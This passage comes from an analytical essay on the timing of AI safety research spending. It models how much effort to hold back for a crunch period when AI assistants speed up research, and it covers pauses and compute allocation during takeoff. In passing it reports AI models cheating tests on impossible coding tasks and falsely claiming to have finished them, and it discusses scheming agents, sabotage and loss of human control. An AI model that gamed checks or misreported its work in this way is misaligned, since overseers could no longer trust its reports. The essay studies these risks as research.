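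| η | pk for holding back half | pk for holding back 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7.2 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Estimates from other kinds of research span most of this range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 0.4 for human labour, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish. It uses 0.14 for money, because extra spending raises the amount of research labour less than proportionally. So even if they accept the same evidence, a funder would need a multiplier of about 7 before holding back half of their money, and a research manager would need about 4 before holding back half of their team's labour.

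The exponent may also fall as a field grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay that compares imaginary companies with different numbers of staff, uses assumptions roughly equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The first fivefold increase in staff raises output 3.1-fold, and the next fiftyfold increase only 3.2-fold. If a field of 800 people could save half its effort for a final period a tenth as long, it would need the equivalent of 8,000 people in that period. The required pk would be about 6, higher than either exponent alone gives, because the field would give up work where returns are good and add it where they are poor.

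With a power function, output still grows without limit as effort grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) argues that this is implausible for research, and that forecasters should also consider how fast technology improves people's ability to use more research effort at once. Suppose safety research could absorb at most five times the ordinary rate of effort. In a six-month crunch period after five ordinary years, the planner could then use at most a third of the budget, whatever the value of k. AI systems that coordinate large teams well would raise this limit. A productivity multiplier measured on a small team does not show how high the limit is.

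Investment gains count in full under constant returns, but they count for much less here because the extra money arrives in an already crowded period. If savings grow by a factor R before the planner spends them, the best split changes as if k were multiplied by R^η. With η = 0.3, a tenfold return has the same effect as doubling k. It lowers the multiplier needed to justify saving half the money from 5 to 2.5, assuming the crunch period is sure to be usable. Funders who expect their investments in AI companies to soar therefore have a reason to save, but a much weaker one than the size of the gain suggests.

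A higher research exponent favours concentrating more effort at the best time, and other assumptions determine when that time is. Cook and Corlouer's standard runs had no productive crunch period, so a higher exponent favoured spending before AI was likely to arrive. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.45, along with a similar change for influence, therefore increased the best rate of spending. With a large late multiplier, a higher exponent favours spending at the end, which is why it favours holding back more in the second table.

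### A multiplier for each task

Safety research is a mixture of tasks, and AI will not speed them all up equally. Let kᵢ be the late multiplier for task i. If early and late work on a task add up to one total, the best way to divide that task's budget is still

late effort / early effort = (T/n) · (p·kᵢ)^(1/(1−η))

A planner who applies one average multiplier to the whole field will do some tasks too early and others too late.

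*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* includes a reply from an advocate of oversight, who proposes a schedule like this. The early work is on scalable oversight, on conceptual and policy problems that AI will do little to speed up, and on problems that a few years of effort could make easy to speed up, such as the theoretical research of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

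Of the three kinds of work, only conceptual and policy work belongs early because its own multiplier is low. Oversight work raises p, the chance that anyone can use the crunch period, so it benefits every task that relies on late AI labour. The third kind raises kᵢ for one task. A planner who considered only today's multipliers would miss the value of oversight and of this third kind of work.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the most useful forecasts for a two-task example. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months. For formalising, which means turning a vague worry into a precise, testable question, he expected roughly a twofold improvement and no large jump within 18 months. He argues that AI can propose twenty definitions of deceptive alignment,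 but somebody has to judge which one captures the real concern. He found that formalising was the main bottleneck in most of his team's five agendas, and said that three of them still lacked sharp questions.

Suppose the late multiplier is 20 for executing experiments and 2 for formalising. The 20 is an illustration, because Africa gives no figure for execution. His forecast for formalising covers 18 months, but the crunch period might be five years away. Suppose also that each task has 50 units of effort, with p = 0.5, η = 0.3, five ordinary years and a six-month crunch period.

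| | Formalising | Executing |
|---|---|---|
| Late multiplier, k | 2 | 20 |
| pk | 1 | 10 |
| Effort in ordinary years | 45 | 14 |
| Effort in crunch period | 5 | 36 |

Formalising takes about three quarters of the early effort, and execution takes nearly nine tenths of the late effort. If the planner had used the average multiplier of 11 for both tasks, they would have saved 53 percent of the effort on each for the crunch period. This mistake would reduce expected output by 2 percent for execution and 10 percent for formalising. The loss would be greater if late experiments needed precise questions to start from, because a planner who had postponed the questions would leave the AI labour with little to do.

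The task-by-task formula omits that dependence, so the planner can schedule each task separately. The dependence can also justify doing some easily automated work early. A researcher trying to define a good explanation of a model's behaviour may need experiments now to see where each definition fails, even if an AI system could run them in a day a few years later.

Africa draws a similar conclusion about funding. He would stop funding mainly people who implement specified experiments, and instead fund open-ended technical work, formalising and researchers with good judgement. He warns that a breakthrough in verifying claims about alignment could suddenly make formalising much easier to automate. In the example, if the multiplier for formalising also rose from 2 to 20, the best plan would hold back 73 percent of the formalising effort instead of 9 percent.

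The example also gives a rough value for early work that changes p or k. If better oversight raised p from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected output of execution would rise by 37 percent and that of formalising by 5 percent. Oversight work therefore increases output mainly in the tasks that AI speeds up most. A planner who doubts that AI will speed up much of safety research has less reason to put oversight first, at least as a way to get more research done.

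Suppose instead that early work could raise the multiplier for formalising from 2 to 10, perhaps by finding cheap tests that show when a definition fails. With p still at 0.5, the best split would yield 52 percent more formalising from the same budget. The planner could spend up to three quarters of that budget on developing such tests and still get more formalising done than without them. The limit is this high because η is low, so losing three quarters of the budget reduces output by only a third. If the attempt had an even chance of failing, and the planner learned the result quickly, the limit would still be just over half the budget.

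## How certain the late multiplier must be

The thresholds so far have depended mostly on the average late multiplier. On that basis, an 80 percent chance of a tenfold multiplier is worth as much as a certain eightfold one. Both give the same average knowledge, but their chances of success differ. A planner who saves all resources for the uncertain tenfold multiplier has a one-in-five chance of facing transformative AI with no new research.

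### Tests for some deferral and for full deferral

Suppose a unit of effort yields one unit of safety knowledge now or k units in the crunch period. Returns are constant (η = 1), and the planner must choose the share to save, s, before knowing k. If the whole budget is one unit and there is no other knowledge, the stock on the arrival date is

R = (1 − s) + s·k

By Cotton-Barratt's rule for problems of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of R. The planner therefore chooses s to maximize the average of ln R over the possible values of k. Saving slightly more changes that average by

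E[(k − 1) / (1 − s + s·k)]

where E means the average. If the planner has saved nothing (s = 0), this equals E[k] − 1, so some deferral pays when the mean of k exceeds one. If the planner has saved everything (s = 1), it equals 1 − E[1/k], so full deferral pays only when the mean of 1/k is at most one. Each further unit saved adds less than the one before, so a multiplier that passes the first test and fails the second calls for something in between.

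When k is known, the two tests give the same result, because k is above one exactly when 1/k is below one. The planner then saves everything or nothing, as in the earlier analysis of constant returns. In this model, the planner therefore splits work between early and late only because k is uncertain.

Investors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth (the Kelly criterion) face the same problem. *On Asymptotic Log-Optimal Buy-and-Hold Strategy* (Hsieh, 2021) gives the condition for putting all the money into one asset, which is that for every other asset, the average ratio of its return to the chosen asset's return is at most one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Frequency-Based Kelly Optimal Portfolio* (2020) describes this condition as the time to "bet the farm". Both tests follow from it if early work is an asset that returns 1 and late work is an asset that returns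 k.

Hsieh considers such a bet too risky in practice. He proves that an investor who buys a mixture that includes the best asset, and holds it for long enough, will do almost as well per period. A safety planner can't count on this because transformative AI arrives only once. The case for the logarithm here is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that argument applies even to a single bet.

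### Why bad outcomes weigh so heavily

Suppose k is either 0.2 or 20, with equal odds. Its mean is 10.1, so some deferral is better than none. But the mean of 1/k is (5 + 0.05)/2, or about 2.5, so full deferral is not optimal. The best share to save is about 60 percent. Raising the good outcome from 20 to a million would increase that share only to 62.5 percent, while raising the bad outcome from 0.2 to 0.52 would make it best to save everything.

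A planner who has saved the whole budget will have a knowledge stock of k on the arrival date, so one more early unit would raise the stock's logarithm by about 1/k. That is 5 in the bad outcome and 0.05 in the good one. One more late unit would add k to the stock, which raises the logarithm by about 1 in both outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely, the early unit is worth more on average, about 2.5, because it adds so much when there is little other knowledge.

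The same tests apply if the uncertainty is about retention, ρ, which k already includes. The usable stock is ρ·R, and its logarithm is ln ρ + ln R. The planner can't change ln ρ, so only k matters. If early work might prove worthless, the mean of k has no upper limit and the planner should always save something.

### When late effort may be worth nothing

A simple case is a crunch period that either works or doesn't. With probability p each saved unit yields k, and otherwise it yields nothing. The best share balances the gain in one outcome against the loss in the other:

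p·(k − 1) / (1 + s·(k − 1)) = (1 − p) / (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (pk − 1) / (k − 1)

The best share to save equals p − (1 − p)/(k − 1), so it never exceeds p, however large k is. With p = 0.8 and k = 10, the best share is 78 percent. Raising k to 100 increases it only to 80 percent, while raising p to 0.9 with k still at 10 increases it to 89 percent.

The table shows how the answer changes when the average multiplier stays at 8.

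| Chance that late effort works, p | Multiplier if it works, k | Share to save |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 100% |
| 80% | 10 | 78% |
| 50% | 16 | 47% |
| 20% | 40 | 18% |

The arrival hazard alone can set a low limit on saving. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance that AI has not arrived after three years is 55 percent, and a planner who must wait that long should save at most that share. If productivity triples in that time, the best share to save is 32 percent, whereas the same tripling justified saving everything under constant returns and average knowledge.

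Late effort may also have some value when things go badly, or even do harm. If m is what a saved unit yields in the bad outcome, the formula becomes

s = p/(1 − m) − (1 − p)/(k − 1)

with the result limited to between 0 and 100 percent. A negative m means that late work destroys useful knowledge, for example by persuading a company that a dangerous system is safe. With p = 0.8 and k = 10, the best share falls from 78 to 38 percent if each bad late unit cancels one good early unit.

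### Existing knowledge

A field that already knows a lot can take more risk with its remaining budget. Let G be the existing stock, as a multiple of what the whole budget would add if the planner spent it now. In the case where late effort either works or yields nothing, the best share becomes

s = (1 + G)·(pk − 1) / (k − 1)

up to a maximum of 100 percent. With p = 0.8 and k = 10, the planner should save the entire budget once G reaches 0.29. With p = 0.5, G would have to reach 1.25. The limit set by p therefore applies to existing knowledge and new effort taken together, and a planner with a large existing stock can exceed it on the new budget.

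G counts only knowledge that still applies on the arrival date, and that knowledge matters most when late effort has failed. Much of the existing stock may still apply if AI arrives early and resembles present systems. But if late effort fails because the final systems are too unfamiliar for anyone to work on effectively, the old knowledge may not apply either, and the planner should be almost as cautious as if it didn't exist.

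### When a gamble is the better plan

The logarithmic rule can't hold down to zero work, because a chance of success can't be negative. In the earlier example, success was impossible below 100 researcher-years of work and certain at a million. The table applies that rule, with p = 0.8 and k = 10, to two budgets, measured in the researcher-years they would buy today.

| Share saved | Chance of success, budget of 10,000 | Chance of success, budget of 300 |
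|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 58% | 20% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 78% | 65% | 28% |
| 95% | 63% | 29% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

With the larger budget, any share between half and 95 percent comes within two percentage points of the best result. With the smaller budget, the planner should save everything, because keeping 22 percent for early work would leave only 67 researcher-years if late effort failed, which is below the minimum needed to achieve anything.

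An S-shaped success curve has the same effect near its flat bottom. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of 0.317 with the standard budget, 0.668 with ten times that budget, and 0.031 with a thousandth of it. A funder offered a gamble with even odds of the larger or smaller budget should accept, because the average chance of success would rise to 0.35. Under a pure logarithmic rule, the funder should refuse. But in the same model, the funder should also refuse a gamble with even odds of gaining or losing half the budget, because the average would fall to 0.30.

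These figures describe bets on starting money, not on late productivity, but they show how much the shape of the curve matters. Cook and Corlouer found only occasional cases in which a funder who expects AI soon should save in case it comes late. One such case required a low initial chance of success, steep gains within reach over the next few decades, a low discount rate, and influence over AI developers that either stayed affordable or mattered little.

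### A small funder in a large field

*Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues that even small donors should consider risk, not just average returns, when making financial investments. A donor who supplies a thousandth of the field's money can't do much to change the field's total knowledge. But when that donor's portfolio loses 10 percent, other donors' portfolios usually lose about as much, so money for the whole cause becomes scarce no matter how many donors there are.

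*Against much financial risk tolerance* makes the same point about small donors, comparing them to small fish in a big pond: "the school as a whole typically faces correlated risk". A critic of the essay replied that the value of charitable work depends less on stock markets than an ordinary investor's welfare does. That may be true of charities that distribute malaria nets, but it is less convincing for AI safety, because AI systems that are better at research would let everyone's savings buy more research at once, and much of the field's future money is already in shares of AI companies.

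A small donor should compare the average of k/R, the value of one more late dollar, with the average of 1/R, the value of one more early dollar. With p = 0.8 and k = 10 again, if the rest of the field saves half its budget, a late dollar is worth 2.7 times as much as an early one, and the small donor should save everything. If the rest of the field saves 90 percent, an early dollar is worth 2.4 times as much as a late one.

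New money can also reverse the answer. Suppose the field saves half, but a productive crunch period attracts enough outside money to make total knowledge five times what the field's own work would have produced. An early dollar is then worth about 1.5 times as much as a late one. The outside money arrives only when late work is productive, so it adds nothing in the outcome where the donor's early dollar matters most.

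### What has to go right

Late effort is worthwhile only if four conditions hold. A crunch period with productive AI assistants must occur before transformative AI arrives, the people who control the resources must recognise the crunch period, it must last long enough for them to act, and they must be able to trust the research that AI produces. The probability p that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones.

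| Chance of each condition | p | Share to save, k = 10 | Share to save, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| 80% | 41% | 34% | 40% |
| 70% | 24% | 16% | 23% |

The conditions are related. For example, a long crunch period is easier to recognise than a short one. Multiplying four estimates made separately could therefore underestimate p.

Recent evidence makes some kind of crunch period likely. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The think tank IFP describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP infers from the letter that these companies are close to fully automating AI research.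 If so, capable assistants will probably exist before transformative AI. But the letter is about AI research in general and doesn't establish that safety research will speed up as much.

Recognizing the start of the crunch period may be harder. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but as the haze thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it. A planner who waits for a definite starting point could use up much of the crunch period deciding whether it has begun.

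Even people who recognise the danger may not act. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but makes it socially acceptable to leave. Grace (2021) interprets its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as expecting that no AI development will make the danger such common knowledge that people can react without embarrassment. A plan that relies on companies and governments changing course needs this common knowledge, though a planner who controls the money can act without it. The July letter suggests that many employees, at least, no longer find it too embarrassing to speak up.

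The period may also be too short. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns that if AI becomes good at science in general only late in an intelligence explosion, much of the time for alignment research may already have passed. Governments could lengthen the period, but Axios quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out a pause because China would not join it.

*Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founding announcement of a new nonprofit for alignment theory, argues that if separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few research cycles. Resolution hopes to speed up these cycles by bringing the groups into one organisation, but its founders are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved aren't working against them.

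### Whether people can trust the output

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the last condition. It models AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on making Agent N+1 safe. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

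The plan depends on the original Agent 0 not scheming and on every later assessment being sound. If each of five assessments had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious undetected error, the chance that none of them had such an error would be 77 percent. That would be the upper limit on p, and any doubt about the other conditions would lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if the agents do honest work that contains errors nobody notices. Developers would then deploy a misaligned system while believing they had good evidence that it was safe. The plan could also fail if agents sabotaged the research or nobody found a solution, but Bowkis and colleagues set those cases aside.

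The problem comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Fuzzy tasks lack the clear standard of success that crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have. They are hard to supervise if human judgement about them is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an honesty test reveals about a much more capable system. Researchers can't give the system an opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes and judge how well the results carry over.

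Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later work exposed the mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the experiment that reveals a mistake could itself be a catastrophe. According to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, feedback tends to be more dangerous to collect the more directly it measures the outcome that matters.

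Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes by AI researchers will be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers will also have more work to check in less time, and some arguments may become too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.

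AI models already often produce false results on tasks that are too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the figures don't measure how many false results would pass review in real safety research.

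Errors that occur together are a further problem, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of Agent N+1 but share an assumption about how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about six in a million. If all ten depend on an assumption with a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance rises to at least 10 percent. Agents that share training data and internal parameters are also likely to share mistakes.

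Correlated errors affect how much to save, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a fifth of late research is worthless and the late multiplier k would otherwise be 10. If the errors are scattered across many independent projects, the multiplier will almost certainly be close to 8, and the planner should save everything. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that all the late work fails together, the average is still 8, but the planner should save 78 percent.

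Reviewers who know that AI research contains errors they can't find may give all of it less weight. Suppose this caution halves the multiplier k from 10 to 5 but raises p from 0.8 to 0.95, because nobody relies on a single impressive result any more. With a budget of 10,000 researcher-years, the best plan's chance of success then falls from 64.8 to 64.6 percent, so a planner should be almost indifferent between the original multiplier and one that is half as large but much more dependable.

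Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to improve reliability. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, but it is hard to find out whether it has. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and existing methods such as debate between AI systems don't show how to combine answers whose errors are related.

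Some proposed experiments would provide evidence about p before the crunch period. Researchers could give an agent the records of a project completed after the agent's training data ends and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could have non-experts supervise work that experts can grade. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another, with AI help, tried to find them. Another proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new results, leaving people with less to check and fewer hidden connections to track.

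### Research with checkable results

Work with a clear measure of success is less exposed to these problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, answer Bowkis and colleagues by choosing failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. Benchmark scores then show whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. The AI agents must describe each method before they see its results, and one of the benchmarks used to test it stays hidden from them.

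This makes a false success less likely, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks proxies, and they distinguish this work from harder problems such as scalable oversight. When their agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Their reply therefore supports a higher p for well-understood failures but does little to address the worry about unfamiliar ones.

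Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Resolution's founders, two of whom co-wrote the Bowkis paper, want to make more of the work checkable by combining experiments with theory. They believe "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but add that their proofs will concern simplified cases, so even a formal proof will leave room for further testing.

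A planner should therefore use a different p for each kind of work. If k is 10 for both, the planner should spend 89 percent of the budget late for research with a 90 percent chance of usable late results, and 33 percent late for research with a 40 percent chance. A safety assessment needs both kinds of work, however, and many reliable measurements won't show that a new system is safe if people misjudge what they mean.

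AI output may also become less likely to be trustworthy during the crunch period. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Resolution's chief scientist expects a "phase shift" as AI passes human intelligence. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good until that point, after which models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. If he is right, a planner should spend more of the reserve at the start of the crunch period, while people can still check the results, even if the assistants would be faster later.

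Resolution plans to commit its own money in stages. It wants to raise $100 million to $150 million first and to prepare to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that automated research works across many projects at once.

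## Models in which safety research improves as AI capability rises

So far, the planner has supplied the late multiplier as a number. A model can instead make both the productivity of safety research and the danger from AI increase with AI capability. A planner who waits for better research tools then also faces more dangerous systems in the meantime.

The economist Gan models safety research that improves as AI capability rises in two papers from 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers when a laboratory should pause development to do safety research, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* covers how it should divide its computing power between safety and other uses as development goes on.

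### Danger and knowledge in Gan's model

Both papers cover only the takeoff period, during which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and it uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

danger per month = [a(F) + b(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

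Here a(F) is the danger of operating a model of capability F for a month, and b(F) is the danger of advancing capability by one unit. Slower development adds months of operating danger, but the danger of advancing depends only on how far capability moves. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both dangers down. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the danger of every later month. Knowledge grows according to

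dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − δ · (dF/dt) · S

The safety yield, σ(F), is the monthly gain in knowledge at safety's usual 5 percent of compute, and y(s) adjusts for other shares. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share, so y is 2.16 at 55 percent and 2.74 at 100 percent. The last term, transfer loss, reduces the value of existing knowledge as capability advances. If δ is 0.69, half of the knowledge from the start of the takeoff period still applies at the end.

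The numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. It put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime that caps each company's risk. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute. To lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent, the year of research has to remove about 64 percent of all later danger, so σ is 0.086. A month of research then removes 8.3 percent of later danger.

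Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the second half of the capability range. Development accelerates so much that the laboratory covers this half in the last three months.

### The value of a month's pause

Take the simplest case, in which the yield is constant and no knowledge loses value. A pause stops the danger of advancing, but the current model keeps running. Let w be the danger of operating it for a month, A the total danger still ahead, and m the knowledge gained per month of pause. A short pause then reduces total danger, per month of pause, by

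m · A − w

Suppose the laboratory moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, raising the safety share to 55 percent. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.186, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes 0.255 of the 1.386. The value of a month's pause then falls steadily and turns negative at month 16.7. By then the current model is dangerous to operate, and too little future danger remains for new knowledge to make up for that by reducing it.

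Waiting can pay only if later research is more productive or its results last better.

### The test for a later pause

Suppose the laboratory pauses at date t for τ months, then resumes its original development path τ months late. The pause adds mτ units of knowledge. Some of this may stop applying as capability advances, so let z(u) be the part that still applies at a later date u on the original path. If λ(u) is the danger per month on that path, the pause reduces it to λ(u) · e^(−z(u)). Operating the current model during the pause adds danger, which falls as knowledge accumulates and comes to

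E = w · (1 − e^(−mτ)) / m

The net saving from the pause is the danger it removes from the rest of the path, minus E. To compare an early pause at t₁ with a later one of the same length at t₂, Gan subtracts one saving from the other. If T is the end of the takeoff period, the later pause is better when

∫[t₂ to T] λ · (e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) du > ∫[t₁ to t₂] λ · (1 − e^(−z₁)) du + E₂ − E₁

The left side is the extra protection the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection the early pause would have given between the two dates, plus the change in exposure during the pause.

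The ratio z₂/z₁ is this model's late multiplier, again the productivity gain times the retention gain:

k = [σ(F₂) / σ(F₁)] · e^(δ(F₂ − F₁))

Gan applied the test to a 12-month pause with 55 percent of compute devoted to safety research. The table shows the best month to start the pause and how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent.

| Yield at the end, relative to the start | Knowledge retained | Best start (month) | Fall if the pause starts at once (points) | Fall at the best start (points) |
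|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Tripling the yield doesn't change the best start time because a year-long pause at the beginning already adds 2.2 units of knowledge, enough to remove 89 percent of later danger, so a higher yield can remove little more. A pause of only a few days leaves most of the danger in place, and tripling the yield does favour waiting under Gan's version of the test for very short pauses.

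If half the knowledge loses its value by the end of the period, when the danger is greatest, the 2.2 units shrink to 1.1 and remove only 67 percent of the danger. A pause at month 9.2 does better if the yield is also rising. The yield is by then 22 percent higher than at the start, and a 14 percent larger share of the results lasts to the end, so 1.55 units survive and remove 79 percent of the danger.

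The late multiplier at month 9.2 is therefore only about 1.4. It would reach 6 at the end of the takeoff period (tripled yield times doubled retention), but a planner who waited until then would already have faced all the danger. At month 9.2, about 94 percent of the danger in the standard scenario is still ahead.

The table also shows that the pause's start date matters less than how much knowledge is retained. With a tripled yield, losing half the knowledge lowers the result by 15 percentage points if the pause starts at once, and choosing the best start date recovers only 3 of those points. With a takeoff period of 36 months, Gan found that the best start remained at month 0 in the first two cases but moved to month 21.3 with half retention alone and month 26.1 with both changes. In the last case, waiting until the best date added 6 points.

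The overall probability of catastrophe doesn't affect these dates. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Using a lower figure reduces the danger in every month by the same proportion, so the best start date doesn't change.

### Limits on monthly danger

A regulator may also cap the danger in any single month. The AI Futures Project suggested a limit of 1 percent per company. A cap can force a pause to start later than would otherwise be best. With a tripled yield, half retention and a cap of 0.15 a month for all companies together, a 12-month pause keeps the danger below the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, research is too unproductive and its results fade too much to protect the final models, and after then, the danger has already exceeded the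 cap. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 without the cap. Under a stricter cap of about 0.05, no 12-month pause is enough.

A laboratory can also obey a cap on danger by slowing development whenever danger reaches the cap and moving the freed compute to safety research. Because danger rises steeply, most of this delay comes late. Gan compared such a cap with an early pause, each set to delay development by a year. The table shows how much each lowers the probability of catastrophe. The pause lowers it slightly less than in the earlier table because the laboratory resumes capability research with its full share of compute, which speeds up the rest of development.

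| Safety research | Pause with safety research (points) | Monthly cap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard yield | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| Yield triples | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Half of knowledge retained | 41.9 | −1.9 |
| Quarter of the standard yield | 20.8 | −24.5 |

Late delay is the better choice if the yield triples. If research is weak, the cap raises the probability of catastrophe by 24.5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends extra months operating dangerous models and learns little from them. The pause lowers the probability in every row. Relying on late delay is therefore much riskier for a planner who is unsure how fast safety research will improve.

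### How productive research must be

A cap on danger, combined with a deadline, also sets a minimum for the productivity of safety research. Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's standard cap of 0.0492. Reducing it by that factor takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of knowledge. With all compute in safety research, the laboratory learns 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months if development may finish at most a year late. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can therefore meet both the cap and the deadline.

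That minimum is optimistic, because the laboratory also needs compute to develop the AI. Gan describes a plan that works at 69 percent. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. At the productivity Gan assumes, this plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 2 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the total value of services, because the later services are worth much more.

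A rising yield helps this plan only a little because so much of the plan's research happens at the start. If the yield triples, the required productivity falls from 69 percent to 64 percent. If half the knowledge loses its value, the required productivity rises to 107 percent, which is higher than Gan assumes.

### Safety compute and customer compute

A laboratory can get more safety research by pausing, but in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* it can instead take compute from customers while development continues. Gan's planner minimizes total danger, subject to limits on lost customer services and on any delay, which can last at most 12 months. The standard limit on lost services is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period.

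Let s be the share of compute for safety and i the share for customers. Gan assumes diminishing returns of the square-root kind for both, so one more unit of safety compute is worth an amount proportional to A · σ / √s, where A is again the danger still ahead. One more unit for customers is worth an amount proportional to V / √i, where V reflects how much compute the laboratory has, how good its models are, and the discount on later services. On the best path the two are equal, and therefore

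s / i is proportional to (A · σ / V)²

This ratio can rise only while σ grows faster than V grows and A shrinks. Because of the square root, V grows at half the rate of compute, less the discount rate, plus half the growth rate of service quality. A shrinks at the rate λ/A, where λ is the current danger per month. Safety compute should therefore rise relative to customer compute when

growth of σ > λ/A + 5.5% a month + half the growth rate of quality

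The 5.5 percent is half the growth rate of compute (half is 5.8 percent a month) minus the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The other two terms are never negative, so a yield that grows by less than 5.5 percent a month can't reverse the order. In Gan's scenario, service quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. If the yield also rises exponentially with capability, it must grow by more than a factor of √10, or about 3.16, just to outpace the quality term, so a threefold rise can't reverse the order at any date.

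Passing these two thresholds is not enough, because the yield also has to make up for the shrinking danger ahead and the growth of compute. As a rough check, if danger and the pace of development follow Gan's full-speed path, the yield would have to rise about 16-fold over the takeoff period for the ratio to increase at any point.

Front-loading safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe more than a constant safety share does. With the standard limit on lost services, a constant share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability from 75 to 57.7 percent. A plan that can change the share at one milestone lowers it to 52.1 percent by giving safety 25.8 percent of compute for about the first year and 5 percent afterwards. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety, cuts that share to 5 percent halfway up the capability range, and lowers the probability to 51.0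 percent.

These percentages are shares of a compute stock that grows eightfold, so 5 percent at the end is as much compute as 40 percent at the start. The twelve-stage plan therefore front-loads safety's share of compute but still uses roughly as much compute for safety research in its last month as in its first.

**Taking compute from capability research.** The laboratory could also take compute for safety from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but delays better services. Under the standard limit, Gan finds that this sacrifices less than taking compute from customers if customers can use less than 63.5 percent of all compute once development is complete. If the limit on lost services is higher, slowing research becomes worthwhile even if customers can use all the compute, and the best plans do most of the slowing at the start.

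### The assumptions behind early safety compute

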